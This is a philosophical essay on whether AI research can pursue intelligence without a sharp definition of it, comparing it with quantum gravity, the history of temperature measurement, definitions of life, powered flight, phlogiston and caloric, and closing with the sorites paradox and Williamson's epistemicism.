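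Nearly everyone agrees that the new theory must reproduce the successful results of general relativity, a condition the physicist Steven Carlip calls the "zeroth test". But physicists haven't settled how much of general relativity a theory must reproduce or what would show that it does. Crowther concludes that there are almost as many conceptions of quantum gravity as approaches to it. The defenders are therefore right that the goal is unsettled, and it may be even less settled than they suppose.

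### Listing likenesses and differences

Defenders can use quantum gravity in two ways. The simpler is as a counterexample to a critic's claim that nobody can sensibly pursue a goal without a sharp definition of it. Physicists are looking for quantum gravity without a sharp definition of it, and the critic would have to say that their search isn't sensible either. AI research doesn't have to resemble physics for the counterexample to work, because the critic's claim was about every kind of research.

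But the counterexample doesn't settle whether AI research is sensible. If defenders argue that it is because the search for quantum gravity is, they are arguing from analogy, and the strength of their argument depends on how similar the two cases are.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way of judging such arguments. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) explains it with her example of someone who wonders whether there are people on the Moon. The person lists the features of the Earth and the Moon in two columns. The known likenesses, such as both being round, form the *positive analogy*. The known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* contains whatever the person doesn't yet know, including whether the Moon has people.

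Counting the entries on each side wouldn't settle the question, because Hesse required more than some observable likenesses. She also required that the features of the familiar case be causally connected with one another, and that the other case not be known to lack any essential feature of the familiar one. For example, we can't infer that the Moon has people because it is round like the Earth, since people don't depend on the Earth's roundness but do depend on its air, which the Moon lacks.

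Here is a similar table for quantum gravity and AI.

| | Quantum gravity | Replicating intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A minimal description with disputed requirements | Rough descriptions and rival definitions | Alike |
| Approaches | String theory, loop quantum gravity and others | Several, with different views of what to reproduce | Alike |
| Limits on the answer | Two exact and very successful theories | Examples of what people can do | Different |
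| Product | A theory | A working machine | Different |
| Tests | No decisive data | Researchers can test systems every day | Different |
| Whether there is a single right answer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

AI research and the search for quantum gravity both have a loosely specified goal and rival schools, but that can't be what makes the search for quantum gravity reasonable. People who look for the meaning of life have both too. The argument works only if some other feature explains why physicists can do good work despite these handicaps, and if AI research shares that feature.

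The best candidate is the pair of exact theories. If somebody proposes a new theory of gravity, physicists can try to work out what it implies for the orbits of the planets and compare the result with general relativity, which already predicts them correctly. A theory that fails this comparison is wrong, whatever else its author wants from quantum gravity. Physicists can therefore reject wrong answers before they have the right one, like the slave in the *Meno*.

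AI researchers have nothing as exact. They do have the agreed examples, which rule out any machine that cannot learn an unfamiliar game or follow a simple story. But nobody has equations for human abilities that would let researchers calculate how well a machine should do, or how closely it must match people. If a search with a loose goal needs exact theories to limit it, the analogy breaks Hesse's rule about essential differences. If the search only needs some way to reject wrong answers, the analogy holds for machines that plainly fall short and gets weaker as they improve.

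The milder requirement seems right, because even in physics the exact theories do not determine which proposal is best. Smolin (2017), in *What are we missing in our search for quantum gravity?*, counts at least half a dozen approaches that get part of the way to a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists use general relativity and quantum theory to reject bad proposals, then argue about which of the remaining ones is best. AI researchers can do something similar, but their criteria for rejecting proposals are much less precise.

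The difference in product helps the defenders because engineers could build a machine that did everything people do without understanding how it worked, whereas nobody can have a theory of quantum gravity without stating it. Engineers could therefore reach their goal with less knowledge than physicists need. But the difference also hurts the defenders, because physicists can study a theory's equations to find out which requirements it meets, while a machine's performance may reveal less about whether it is intelligent, as with the pocket calculator. Physicists also assume that something definite happens at the centre of a black hole, whichever school's definition is accepted. It is less clear that there is always a fact about whether a machine is intelligent.

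Experiments are much easier to do in AI than in quantum gravity. To probe the Planck scale directly, physicists would need particles with energies of about 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, produces collisions of about 10⁴ GeV, which is too low by a factor of 10¹⁵. Quanta Magazine quotes Crowther as saying that direct tests may never be possible. Physicists have also tested indirectly, by looking for small violations of Lorentz invariance, a symmetry of relativity that a few approaches suggest might break down, and found none. Others have proposed laboratory experiments to find out whether gravity can put two objects into a joint quantum state.

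An AI researcher, by contrast, can test a system on thousands of problems in an afternoon and see whether yesterday's change improved it. A vague goal should do less harm when researchers can find and correct mistakes this quickly.

This advantage is smaller than it looks because, as Muehlhauser conceded, it is hard to know how much a better score contributes towards AGI. Physicists have a similar difficulty. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (Crowther 2014) reports a complaint by Jeremy Butterfield and Isham that there is no agreement even on what sort of data would be relevant to quantum gravity. For example, nobody has fully explained why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Some approaches to quantum gravity treat this as evidence that the theory must account for, but most do not. AI researchers have far more results than physicists, but both argue about which results matter.

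The table therefore supports a modest conclusion, that the comparison with quantum gravity gives some reason to think AI researchers can work sensibly towards a loosely defined goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that an argument from analogy often aims only to persuade people to take an idea seriously. Charles Darwin said that the analogy with breeding domestic animals and plants made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then looked at how many facts the theory explained. Whether AI researchers are working sensibly depends on evidence from AI itself, such as whether their tests track the abilities they want to reproduce.

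### The cost of an unclear goal

The comparison can also help the critics. According to Smolin, thousands of researchers have worked on quantum gravity over a century without reaching a satisfactory conclusion. Crowther contends that the theory is so hard to find partly because nobody is clear about what it should achieve, or what people can reasonably expect of it. If she is right, the search may have suffered from the same lack of a clear goal that the critics complain of, and defenders can't cite it as an example of a science that gets along well without defining its goal.

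Her claim is hard to test, since nobody can repeat the last hundred years with a clearer goal. The search has also been difficult because the mathematics is very hard and the relevant conditions are out of experimental reach. In *Defining a crisis*, Crowther treats the lack of experiments and the unclear goal as two great, related difficulties. When physicists have few results to guide them, they rely more on their principles, so disagreement about the principles does more damage. This suggests that a loose goal would hinder AI researchers less than it has hindered physicists, though it would still hinder them somewhat.

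The dispute about high energies shows how a vague goal could damage research. If Crowther and Linnemann are right, a physicist who demands UV-completeness might reject a good theory of quantum gravity. Many physicists may have made a similar mistake in dismissing mixed theories, in which gravity is not quantum. Crowther thinks that such criticisms partly reflect untested expectations about what a theory of quantum gravity should be like. A vague goal makes these mistakes easier because each researcher fills in the missing requirements with unexamined assumptions. It also encourages the misunderstandings between schools that Isham described. Nguyen has a similar worry about scattered evaluations in AI.

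But Crowther's proposal lets physicists continue their research before they have a definition. She wants them to set out their reasons for seeking the theory as they go, and to work out which of the resulting conditions are requirements and which are only hopes. She describes her own conclusions as provisional, and warns that even her minimal description could lead physicists to overlook other solutions. Some of the infinities in general relativity might call for a different, non-quantum theory of gravity, which people could miss if they consider those infinities only as problems for quantum gravity.

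A definition that came too early could also do harm. If physicists had agreed forty years ago that a theory of quantum gravity must unify all the forces, they would have ruled out loop quantum gravity before anyone had developed it. Nobody yet knows whether that would have saved time or missed the best opportunity. AI researchers would run the same risk if they all adopted one definition of intelligence now, because it might leave out something important.

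Crowther's advice would suit AI research too. Researchers could take a list of features like Nguyen's and say which ones a machine must have and which are only desirable. They might disagree about whether it needs a body, or whether it has to learn from as few examples as a child does. But each group would know what the others were trying to build, and could see when one group's success didn't meet another's standard.

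The critics can therefore fairly say that an unclear goal may slow research and send some of it in the wrong direction. This criticism is much milder than calling the researchers deluded, and it gives them a reason to clarify their aims as they go rather than give up. But the defenders cannot use quantum gravity to show that a search with a loosely defined goal can succeed, because physicists are still searching for a theory of it. To show that, the defenders need examples of sciences that began without definitions and later found what they were looking for.

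## Comparing other sciences that began without definitions

Several sciences began without a definition of their subject and still found what they were looking for. Muehlhauser gives the examples of number and the self-driving car. But looking only at successes would suggest that definitions never matter. Chemists spent much of the eighteenth century studying phlogiston, which doesn't exist. We should therefore compare successes with failures and ask whether anybody could have told them apart at the time.

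### Thermometers before a theory of heat

People have always felt that some things are hotter than others, but they have really understood temperature for less than two hundred years, according to Machin's *Evolution of temperature measurement* (2024). Thermometers are much older. In the 1590s Galileo made a thermoscope, a bulb of air on top of a tube of water. Warming the air pushed the water down, which showed that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. A few years later Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua, added a scale. He marked the water level when he packed snow around the bulb, and again when he heated it with a candle flame.

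To give two thermometers the same scale, their makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* list more than twenty proposals made between 1600 and 1771, including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". A thermometer made in 1754, now in Utrecht, has eighteen scales side by side so that its owner could convert between them.

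Hot summers were a poor choice of fixed point for a thermometer, because some are hotter than others. Better candidates were hard to check, since showing that water always boils at the same temperature seems to require a thermometer that already has fixed points. According to Chang, people started with what they could feel. A thermoscope's readings matched their sense of hot and cold often enough that they came to trust it, and then they could use it to correct that sense. For example, if you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may also correct it.

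Scientists found that water does not always boil at the same temperature. A committee set up by the Royal Society in 1776 recommended a standard air pressure, because the boiling point varies with the weather. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc found a worse problem: water grew more than a degree hotter between its first bubbles and a full boil, and dissolved air seemed to make it bubble early. He shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the air, and the purified water boiled at 112°C. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100°C in a metal vessel and at more than 101°C in a glass one.

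Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, and this worked. When François Marcet heated water to over 105°C in 1842, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. But around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam could also cool below its normal temperature without condensing if the air had no dust in it. Scientists had used the steam point as a standard for a century without knowing that its reliability depended on the dust in ordinary, unfiltered air.

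### Choosing a fluid

Fixed points settle only two marks on a thermometer, and its maker must decide how to space the degrees between them. Even spacing is the obvious method, but it gives different readings with different fluids. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. Chang calls this the problem of *nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law. We cannot see temperature, so we infer it from something we can see, such as the height of a liquid. That inference requires a law connecting the two, but nobody could test the law without already knowing the temperature.

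De Luc tried to solve the problem by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, which should produce a temperature halfway between them. According to NYU, De Luc's scale ran from 0 to 80, so the mixture should have read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. At the time, many scientists thought heat was a fluid, *caloric*, and different versions of this theory implied different temperatures for his mixtures of hot and cold water. John Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued that they must be colder. Neither could prove his claim without a thermometer that both accepted.

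In the 1840s Henri Regnault, a French experimenter, used a test that required no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this *comparability*. Regnault found that mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer with a crystal bulb read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C, because the two kinds of glass expanded differently. He then compared air thermometers filled to different densities, and they stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Not every gas did as well, since a thermometer filled with a sulphurous gas read almost 3 degrees below an air thermometer at about 320°C.

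Regnault's test assumes only that an object has one temperature at a time. But it could easily have failed to single out one type of thermometer, since every type might have failed, or several might have passed while disagreeing with each other. Air thermometers passed and mercury thermometers did not, but this did not show that air thermometers gave true temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) notes that there was no final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

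Agreement between methods had already mattered in the pottery industry. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and got much lower temperatures. NYU reports that Chang considers each of their methods as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and thinks their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

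### Defining temperature, then redefining it

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with Regnault in Paris in 1845 and wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had compared heat passing from a hot place to a cold one with water falling through a mill wheel. He showed that the work an ideal engine could get from a given amount of heat depended only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine used steam or air. In 1848 Thomson proposed that a unit of heat falling by one degree should do the same amount of work anywhere on the scale. According to NYU, this scale agreed with the air thermometer at 0 and 100, but a reading of 200 on the air thermometer corresponded to about 180 on Thomson's scale.

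Carnot had assumed that all the heat that goes into an engine comes out again. James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine turns some of it into work. Thomson then adopted the new theory, "contrary as it is to Carnot's fundamental hypothesis", and went back over the numbers he had worked out from Regnault's measurements of steam. In 1854 he gave a new definition of temperature:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at temperature T₂. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, T₁ is four-thirds of T₂, measured from absolute zero.

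Nobody can build this engine, because it would have to run without friction or heat loss. Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same readings, so he only needed to find out how far real gases differed from an ideal one. He and Joule forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would have stayed at the same temperature, but real gases usually cooled slightly, and the two men could use the amount of cooling to calculate a correction. For the air thermometer, the correction was less than half a degree at 300°C.

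The calculation was circular, since it used air-thermometer readings in place of the absolute temperatures it was supposed to find. But the error was small, and physicists could reduce it further by repeating the calculation with the corrected temperatures. Chang thinks scientists do not need to justify every step as long as each stage improves on the last, though they should check that the corrections for each gas shrink. He also thinks the values of absolute temperature came into being only when physicists found a successful way to connect the abstract concept with real instruments, so Thomson was not approaching true values that already existed.

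Physicists have kept revising how they measure and define temperature since then. They introduced new international temperature scales in 1927, 1948, 1968 and 1990. In 2019, as Machin explains, they stopped defining the kelvin by a property of water and based it on a constant of nature instead.

The history of temperature shows that researchers can measure something, improve the measurements, and find a theory of it before they have a good definition. Getting from Galileo's thermoscope to Thomson's second definition took about 250 years. But those researchers had an advantage that AI researchers may not have, because hot and cold lie on a single scale and people could order most things along it by touch. One person may be better than another at algebra but worse at calming a frightened child, and there may be no single scale on which to compare them. Whether scores on mental tests agree closely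 enough to provide one is a separate question.

### Life

Biologists still have no agreed definition of life. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, describe counterexamples to each proposed definition. Definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. Many researchers who study the origin of life prefer to define life as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. But mules are alive and cannot reproduce, and early cells may have reproduced for a time too inaccurately to evolve this way.

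Cleland and Chyba think these arguments will continue until somebody has a general theory of living things. Like Putnam, they use the example of water. Before anyone knew about molecules, people could only argue over which of water's familiar features mattered most. Alchemists chose its power to dissolve things, so they called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water. Cleland and Chyba admit that nobody can be sure a theory of life is possible. If life is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in nature rather than by human convention, then its definition will always be a matter of choice.

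Primordial Scoop's *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* (2022) warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with water. Scientists understand water far better than life, and they do not know whether life on Earth is typical. Intelligence researchers have a similar shortage of examples, because the clearest ones all come from a single species.

This gap has affected at least one expensive experiment. In 1976 two Viking spacecraft landed on Mars and looked for signs that microbes in the soil were feeding. The head of the biology team said that one test's result would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life if there had been no other data. But another instrument, which nobody had intended as a test for life, found no organic molecules, so most scientists looked for a chemical explanation. Cleland and Chyba describe the reasoning as "no (detected) organics,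 no life", which amounts to adopting a biochemical definition of life without discussing it. It later appeared that the instrument could have missed about a million bacteria in each gram of soil. Its poor sensitivity was at least as much to blame as the definition, but a team that had discussed the definition beforehand might have asked how sensitive the instrument needed to be.

In 2022 the chemist Jan Spacek drew the same conclusion as the critics and said that astrobiologists should drop the word "life" if they could not define it. In *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term 'life'*, Cleland (2022) draws on Putnam and Kripke to reply that scientists can make good use of a word they cannot define. For example, many astrobiologists look for life where there is liquid water because they think life needs it.

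Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that we should stop looking for a definition of life. People who want to define life may mean the everyday concept, which we use to judge that a bird is alive and a table is not. Machery argues that psychologists' evidence about how everyday concepts work shows that no definition will fit this one. Or they may mean a scientific concept. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, explains Machery's objection to this option, which is that the different sciences of life have definitions that seem impossible to reconcile. Each science could have its own definition, but then nobody would have found *the* definition of life.

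Machery's argument is awkward for critics of AI research. Like them, he thinks people have wasted time, energy and money, but he blames those who search for a definition of life, not those who do biology without one. One of the fields he discusses is artificial life, whose founders took their main ideas from AI and wanted to make computer programs that were literally alive. Some of them believed they needed to know what life was before they could make progress. Machery calls this the direction issue, which is much the same as the critics' claim that researchers cannot aim at what they have not defined.

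Biologists meanwhile discovered the structure of DNA and worked out many of the mechanisms of the cell. Schoenmakers quotes the ecologist Rob Hengeveld as saying he "never felt any need for a definition of life" while studying ground beetles. The Nobel prizewinner Jack Szostak, who works on the origin of life, said he had not seen definitions help anyone understand how chemistry turned into biology.

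Hengeveld's remark helps defenders of AI less than Szostak's does, because nobody doubts that a beetle is alive. Mariscal says in *Life* that most people can ignore the doubtful cases, but that some people's work seems to require a clear line. AI researchers work on the doubtful cases, so they are more like chemists who try to make a living cell than like ecologists. Even for those cases, a working definition may be enough. Schoenmakers argues that such definitions are useful when they guide research or help people from different fields communicate, even if they aren't true of every case. Machery himself describes chemists who used the Darwinian definition to set a specific goal, which was to make molecules that copy themselves at an exponential rate, because natural selection seemed to require it.

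### Powered flight

Researchers studied temperature and life to understand them, but AI researchers want to build something, so flight is a closer comparison. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, reports that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein used it in a talk to argue that we can see AI models improving without a precise definition of intelligence. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903, covered 120 feet. By October 1905 they could fly for more than half an hour and cover 24 miles, and they made this progress without needing to define flying. People could object that the machine did not "really" fly because it was clumsy, dangerous and had far less control than a bird, but that objection did not matter to anyone who saw it in the air.

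The disputes over who flew first were more about words than engineering. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had launched a machine that crashed into a river days before the Wrights succeeded. For years the Smithsonian described Langley's machine as the first aeroplane "capable" of carrying a person in sustained flight. Orville Wright was so annoyed that he sent his own machine to a museum in London. Many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, who took off on wheels in 1906, because the Wrights had launched from a rail. Engineers kept building better aeroplanes throughout these disputes.

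But the Wrights had more of a definition to work with than Sohl-Dickstein's argument suggests. Early inventors failed when they copied birds by building machines with flapping wings. In terms of the qua problem, they had pointed to the right examples but picked out the wrong feature. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley described the task as making a surface support a given weight by applying power to the resistance of the air. This is an excellent working definition of what an aeroplane has to do, though it doesn't settle whether a flying squirrel flies. It also separated the wing, which holds the machine up, from the engine, which drives it forward.

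The Wrights could also measure lift, which Cayley's description called for. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables, they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings, and made their own tables. Lift is a force that anyone with a suitable balance can measure, but nobody has an equally simple measure of intelligence.

Vastola finds Sohl-Dickstein's argument reasonable but still thinks people should try to define intelligence, because a rough definition helps them see what they are looking for and which questions they can address. He says the definition only has to be useful. Cayley's description is good evidence that he is right.

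### Terms that named nothing

Chemists began with a description of phlogiston at least as clear as any that AI researchers have of intelligence. In the early eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that burning things give off phlogiston. According to the theory, charcoal must be nearly all phlogiston because it leaves little ash, and a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold no more phlogiston. The theory also held that a metal heated in air crumbles to a powder because it loses its phlogiston. Heating the powder with charcoal, roughly as people do when they smelt ore, was supposed to restore the metal by putting the phlogiston back.

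The theory's main difficulty was that metals get heavier when heating turns them to powder, although they were supposed to lose phlogiston. Some chemists knew about the weight gain before Stahl was born. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier heated metals in sealed vessels and showed that the extra weight came from the air. He explained burning as a substance combining with oxygen rather than losing phlogiston.

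In the 1780s Lavoisier also complained that chemists had made phlogiston a vague principle that nobody had strictly defined, so it could fit any explanation. They said it had weight in some cases but not in others, and that it could pass through the walls of a vessel only some of the time. Critics make almost the same objection to AI, and because Lavoisier was right, phlogiston is a much better precedent for them than anything in the history of temperature.

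Even so, the chemists who believed in phlogiston made real discoveries. They recognised that burning, rusting and breathing are related. Cavendish identified hydrogen as a distinct gas in 1766, and Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele separately produced oxygen, which Priestley named "dephlogisticated air". Their experiments remained useful because other people could repeat them and describe the results in different words. Lavoisier's own system had the same trouble, since his list of chemical elements included caloric.

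The failure of caloric is instructive. William Irvine supposed that the amount of caloric in a body equalled its capacity for heat multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero. By measuring the heat that ice absorbs as it melts, and the change in its capacity, he could calculate the temperature of absolute zero, which he put at about −900°F. Every other substance should have given the same answer, but results from Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace ranged from −600°C to −14,000°C. The true figure is about −273°C. Other believers in caloric avoided this difficulty by saying that some caloric was hidden in chemical combination, in an amount nobody could measure.

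Nobody ever measured vital force, even badly. Vitalists believed that ordinary physics and chemistry could not account for living things, and that explaining them required some further principle. Many took this to mean that chemists could never make the compounds found in animals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a compound found in urine, without using an animal, but vitalists could fall back on processes that nobody had yet reproduced. One of these was fermentation, which Louis Pasteur thought required living yeast. In 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar using juice pressed from yeast, with no living cells in it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Lord Kelvin, the same Thomson who had defined temperature, as saying in 1903 that biologists were once more accepting "a vital principle".

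People who held such views also made real discoveries. Pasteur showed that microbes cause fermentation and that different microbes cause different kinds. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo. He expected each to become half an animal, but each grew into a small, complete larva. Driesch eventually decided that no machine could do this and that a non-physical agent must direct development. He was wrong about the agent, but embryologists still had to explain how one cell of a two-cell embryo could form a whole larva.

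### Looking for a difference between the cases

| Subject | Definition at the start | What kept the research honest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A felt difference between hot and cold | Comparison between instruments | A theory and an exact definition, both revised since |
| Life | Clear examples and a disputed list of features | Experiments on organisms that everyone counted as living | Great progress in biology, but no agreed definition |
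| Powered flight | Birds to look at, and later a good description of the task | Measurements of lift, and crashes | Success, with some dispute over who was first |
| Phlogiston | "What burning things give off" | Weighing, and gases that others could produce | No such substance, but lasting discoveries |
| Caloric | "The fluid that makes things hot" | Measurements of heat | No such fluid, but a theory of engines that Thomson could repair |
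| Vital force | "What living things have and dead matter lacks" | Little that tested the force itself | No such force, but discoveries about microbes and embryos |

The clarity of the starting definitions does not explain which concepts succeeded. Phlogiston began as "what burning things give off", which is no vaguer than "what makes some things feel hot", the starting point for temperature. Phlogiston and caloric failed even though people had said fairly clearly what they were supposed to be, while temperature succeeded from a less clear start.

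The cases differ more in what happened after people chose the word. In the successful ones, independent measurements came to agree. Air thermometers agreed with one another, whereas estimates of absolute zero from caloric theory differed by thousands of degrees. The successful researchers also made testable predictions and changed their minds when those predictions failed. The Wrights discarded the published tables, and Thomson discarded his first definition.

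Chemists who believed in phlogiston also revised their ideas, so willingness to revise a term is weak evidence that a field is making progress. When measured weights contradicted the theory, some of them decided that phlogiston had negative weight. This protected the theory from the evidence and led to no new measurement that might have contradicted it. By contrast, Thomson and Joule used Thomson's second definition of temperature to work out what to look for when they forced gas through a narrow opening, and the gas could have behaved differently.

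An observer at the time would have had trouble applying these tests. In 1693, when Halley complained about thermometers, no two makers agreed, so temperature would have failed the test of independent measurements. It didn't clearly pass until Regnault's work in the 1840s. Phlogiston would have looked promising as late as 1783, when Priestley heated lead powder in hydrogen, which he took to be phlogiston or something very like it. The gas disappeared and the powder turned back into lead, as the theory predicted. People could also see the gain in weight, but successful theories usually have a few awkward facts to explain, and it was reasonable to hope that somebody would explain this one. By the late 1780s the warning signs were much clearer, because Lavoisier had a rival theory that accounted for the weights.

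The tests are therefore better for judging how a research programme is changing than for judging it at the beginning. A critic in 1700 could have said correctly that thermometers disagreed, but would have been wrong to conclude that temperature did not exist.

AI research gets a mixed result on the same tests. Newell and his colleagues' suggestion about chess machines could have been proved wrong, and it was. Most researchers then gave up chess as the standard, admitting that they still had a long way to go. Critics may compare this with changing the properties of phlogiston, but believers in phlogiston made those changes to avoid admitting failure. The change Vastola complains about is more suspicious. If people define intelligence as whatever machines cannot yet do, no machine could ever count as evidence against them.

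### Why the list gives no success rate

About half the sciences in the table succeeded, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often a science without a definition succeeds, because the table includes only cases that are famous or that someone has already used in this argument. Suppose a defender names 20 sciences that began without definitions and succeeded. The success rate is 80 per cent if only 25 ever began that way, but 1 per cent if 2,000 did. The defender's list would look the same in both cases, because people write books about successes such as the study of temperature and forget most projects that came to nothing.

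*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that people who call something beyond understanding have an extremely poor record, citing life, fire and the stars, all of which scientists went on to explain. This evidence is selective because the list can include only things that someone has explained, however many remain unexplained. The page also gives other reasons for thinking that people can understand intelligence. One is that much the same genes gave people brains that could make stone axes and later nuclear reactors, which suggests a common pattern behind many abilities. That argument doesn't depend on the list and is stronger.

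Pessimists can choose their history selectively too. Schoenmakers describes an argument that because more than a hundred proposed definitions of life have failed, the next will probably fail too. But anyone counting failed temperature scales in 1754, when a single thermometer carried eighteen of them, could have drawn the same conclusion about the next scale.

A fairer count would require someone to list research programmes before finding out how they ended, perhaps by taking every one discussed in the scientific journals of a certain year. The list would have to include programmes that began with good definitions, since otherwise we couldn't tell whether lacking one made a difference. The person counting would also have to decide whether phlogiston research failed, since the substance did not exist but its believers discovered oxygen. The result would depend on the date of the count as well,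 since temperature research would have been counted as a failure in 1700 and a success in 1900.

A single case can still be a counterexample. Temperature and flight are better counterexamples than quantum gravity to the claim that research can't succeed without a sharp definition, because people found what they were looking for. Phlogiston shows that a vague central term can do harm, since its vagueness helped chemists keep believing in it after the evidence contradicted it.

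## Telling an unknown boundary from no boundary

Phlogiston was a vague term that did harm, but most vague words are harmless. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, and builders order sand without difficulty. When people say that nobody knows where intelligence begins, they could mean any of four things:

- There is a sharp line, and we don't know where it is. For example, people ask where a snake's tail begins as if there were no answer, but anyone can find the place by following the ribs down to where they stop.
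- There is no sharp line, but there are clear cases on both sides. Noon is day and midnight is night, even if no particular second ends the day.
- Where the line goes depends on purposes or values. A floor that is clean enough for a garage is too dirty for an operating theatre.
- Nothing falls under the concept. We know roughly what a witch with magical powers would be, and there aren't any.

A critic who claims that nothing is really intelligent needs different evidence from one who claims only that the boundary is blurred. Some of the claims can be true together. For example, "old" means something different for a ballerina than for a judge, but knowing that someone is a ballerina doesn't tell us the exact age at which she becomes old.

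### A thousand systems

Suppose engineers build 1,000 systems and test them on 999 tasks that people can do, from following a story to running a business. System 1 can sort a list but fails every task. Each later system can do everything the previous one can, plus one more task, so system 1,000 can do them all. Suppose also that system 1 is not intelligent and system 1,000 is. Lanier, who thought no machine could be intelligent, would reject the second assumption, but most people on both sides of the dispute would accept it.

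One extra task seems too little to turn an unintelligent system into an intelligent one. If so, since system 1 is not intelligent, neither is system 2, nor system 3, and after 999 steps we conclude that system 1,000 is not intelligent either. We could also start at the other end and conclude that system 1 is intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces this puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The puzzle's name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap", and a line of cases like these is called a *sorites series*.

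In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, every system either is intelligent or is not. We can then prove that two neighbours differ:

1. Write down the numbers of all the intelligent systems. The list includes 1,000, so it isn't empty.
2. Any list of positive whole numbers that isn't empty has a smallest member. Call it *k*.
3. System 1 is not intelligent, so *k* is not 1, and there is a system *k* − 1.
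4. System *k* − 1 is not on the list, because *k* is the smallest number there.
5. So system *k* is intelligent and system *k* − 1 is not.

The proof doesn't identify *k*. It also uses no facts about intelligence, and would work just as well for heaps of sand or bald men. It would even work if somebody shuffled systems 2 to 999, though there might then be several places where neighbours differed. So even if we accept the proof, it gives us no reason to think anything important happens at *k*.

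### Williamson's hidden line

In *Vagueness*, Williamson (1994) accepts the conclusion and defends *epistemicism*, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. According to epistemicists, removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something that is not a heap, and one of the 999 tasks makes the difference between a system that is not intelligent and one that is.

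Suppose the line falls between systems 612 and 613. Williamson thinks it falls there because of how people use the word, but nobody knows everything about that use or how it determines the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports that he compares this with long-range weather forecasting, where a butterfly in Tokyo might cause a tornado in Kansas.

He explains our ignorance with *margin-for-error* principles. Suppose someone judges by eye that a tree is more than 20 metres tall, and it is 20 metres and one centimetre. The judgement is correct, but it is luck rather than knowledge, because the person would have said the same of a tree just under 20 metres. People can know by eye that a tree is over 20 metres only if it exceeds that height by a safe margin. Likewise, we can know that a system is not intelligent only if the next system isn't intelligent either. Since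 system 613 is intelligent, nobody can know that system 612 is not.

We could measure the tree, but Williamson doesn't think any measurement would reveal where intelligence begins. He explains in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* that the risk of error in borderline cases comes from the word, not the object. If people had used "bald" very slightly differently, it would have stood for a slightly stricter standard, and no speaker could have noticed the difference. Someone who called a man at the boundary bald would then have been wrong, even though the words and the scalp were the same. So even a person who knew everything about system 613 would not know that it was intelligent.

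Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that epistemicists have to make it credible that these lines exist and explain why we cannot find them. The proof about neighbours makes their existence credible to anyone who accepts classical logic. But it is very hard to see how people's loose use of a word could give it an exact boundary. Speakers may be as reluctant to say that system 550 is intelligent as to say that it isn't, so their use gives no reason to put it on either side. Williamson answers that a statement is false if nothing makes it true, so system 550 would not be intelligent. But if our basic word had meant "lacking intelligence", the same rule would seem to make system 550 intelligent.

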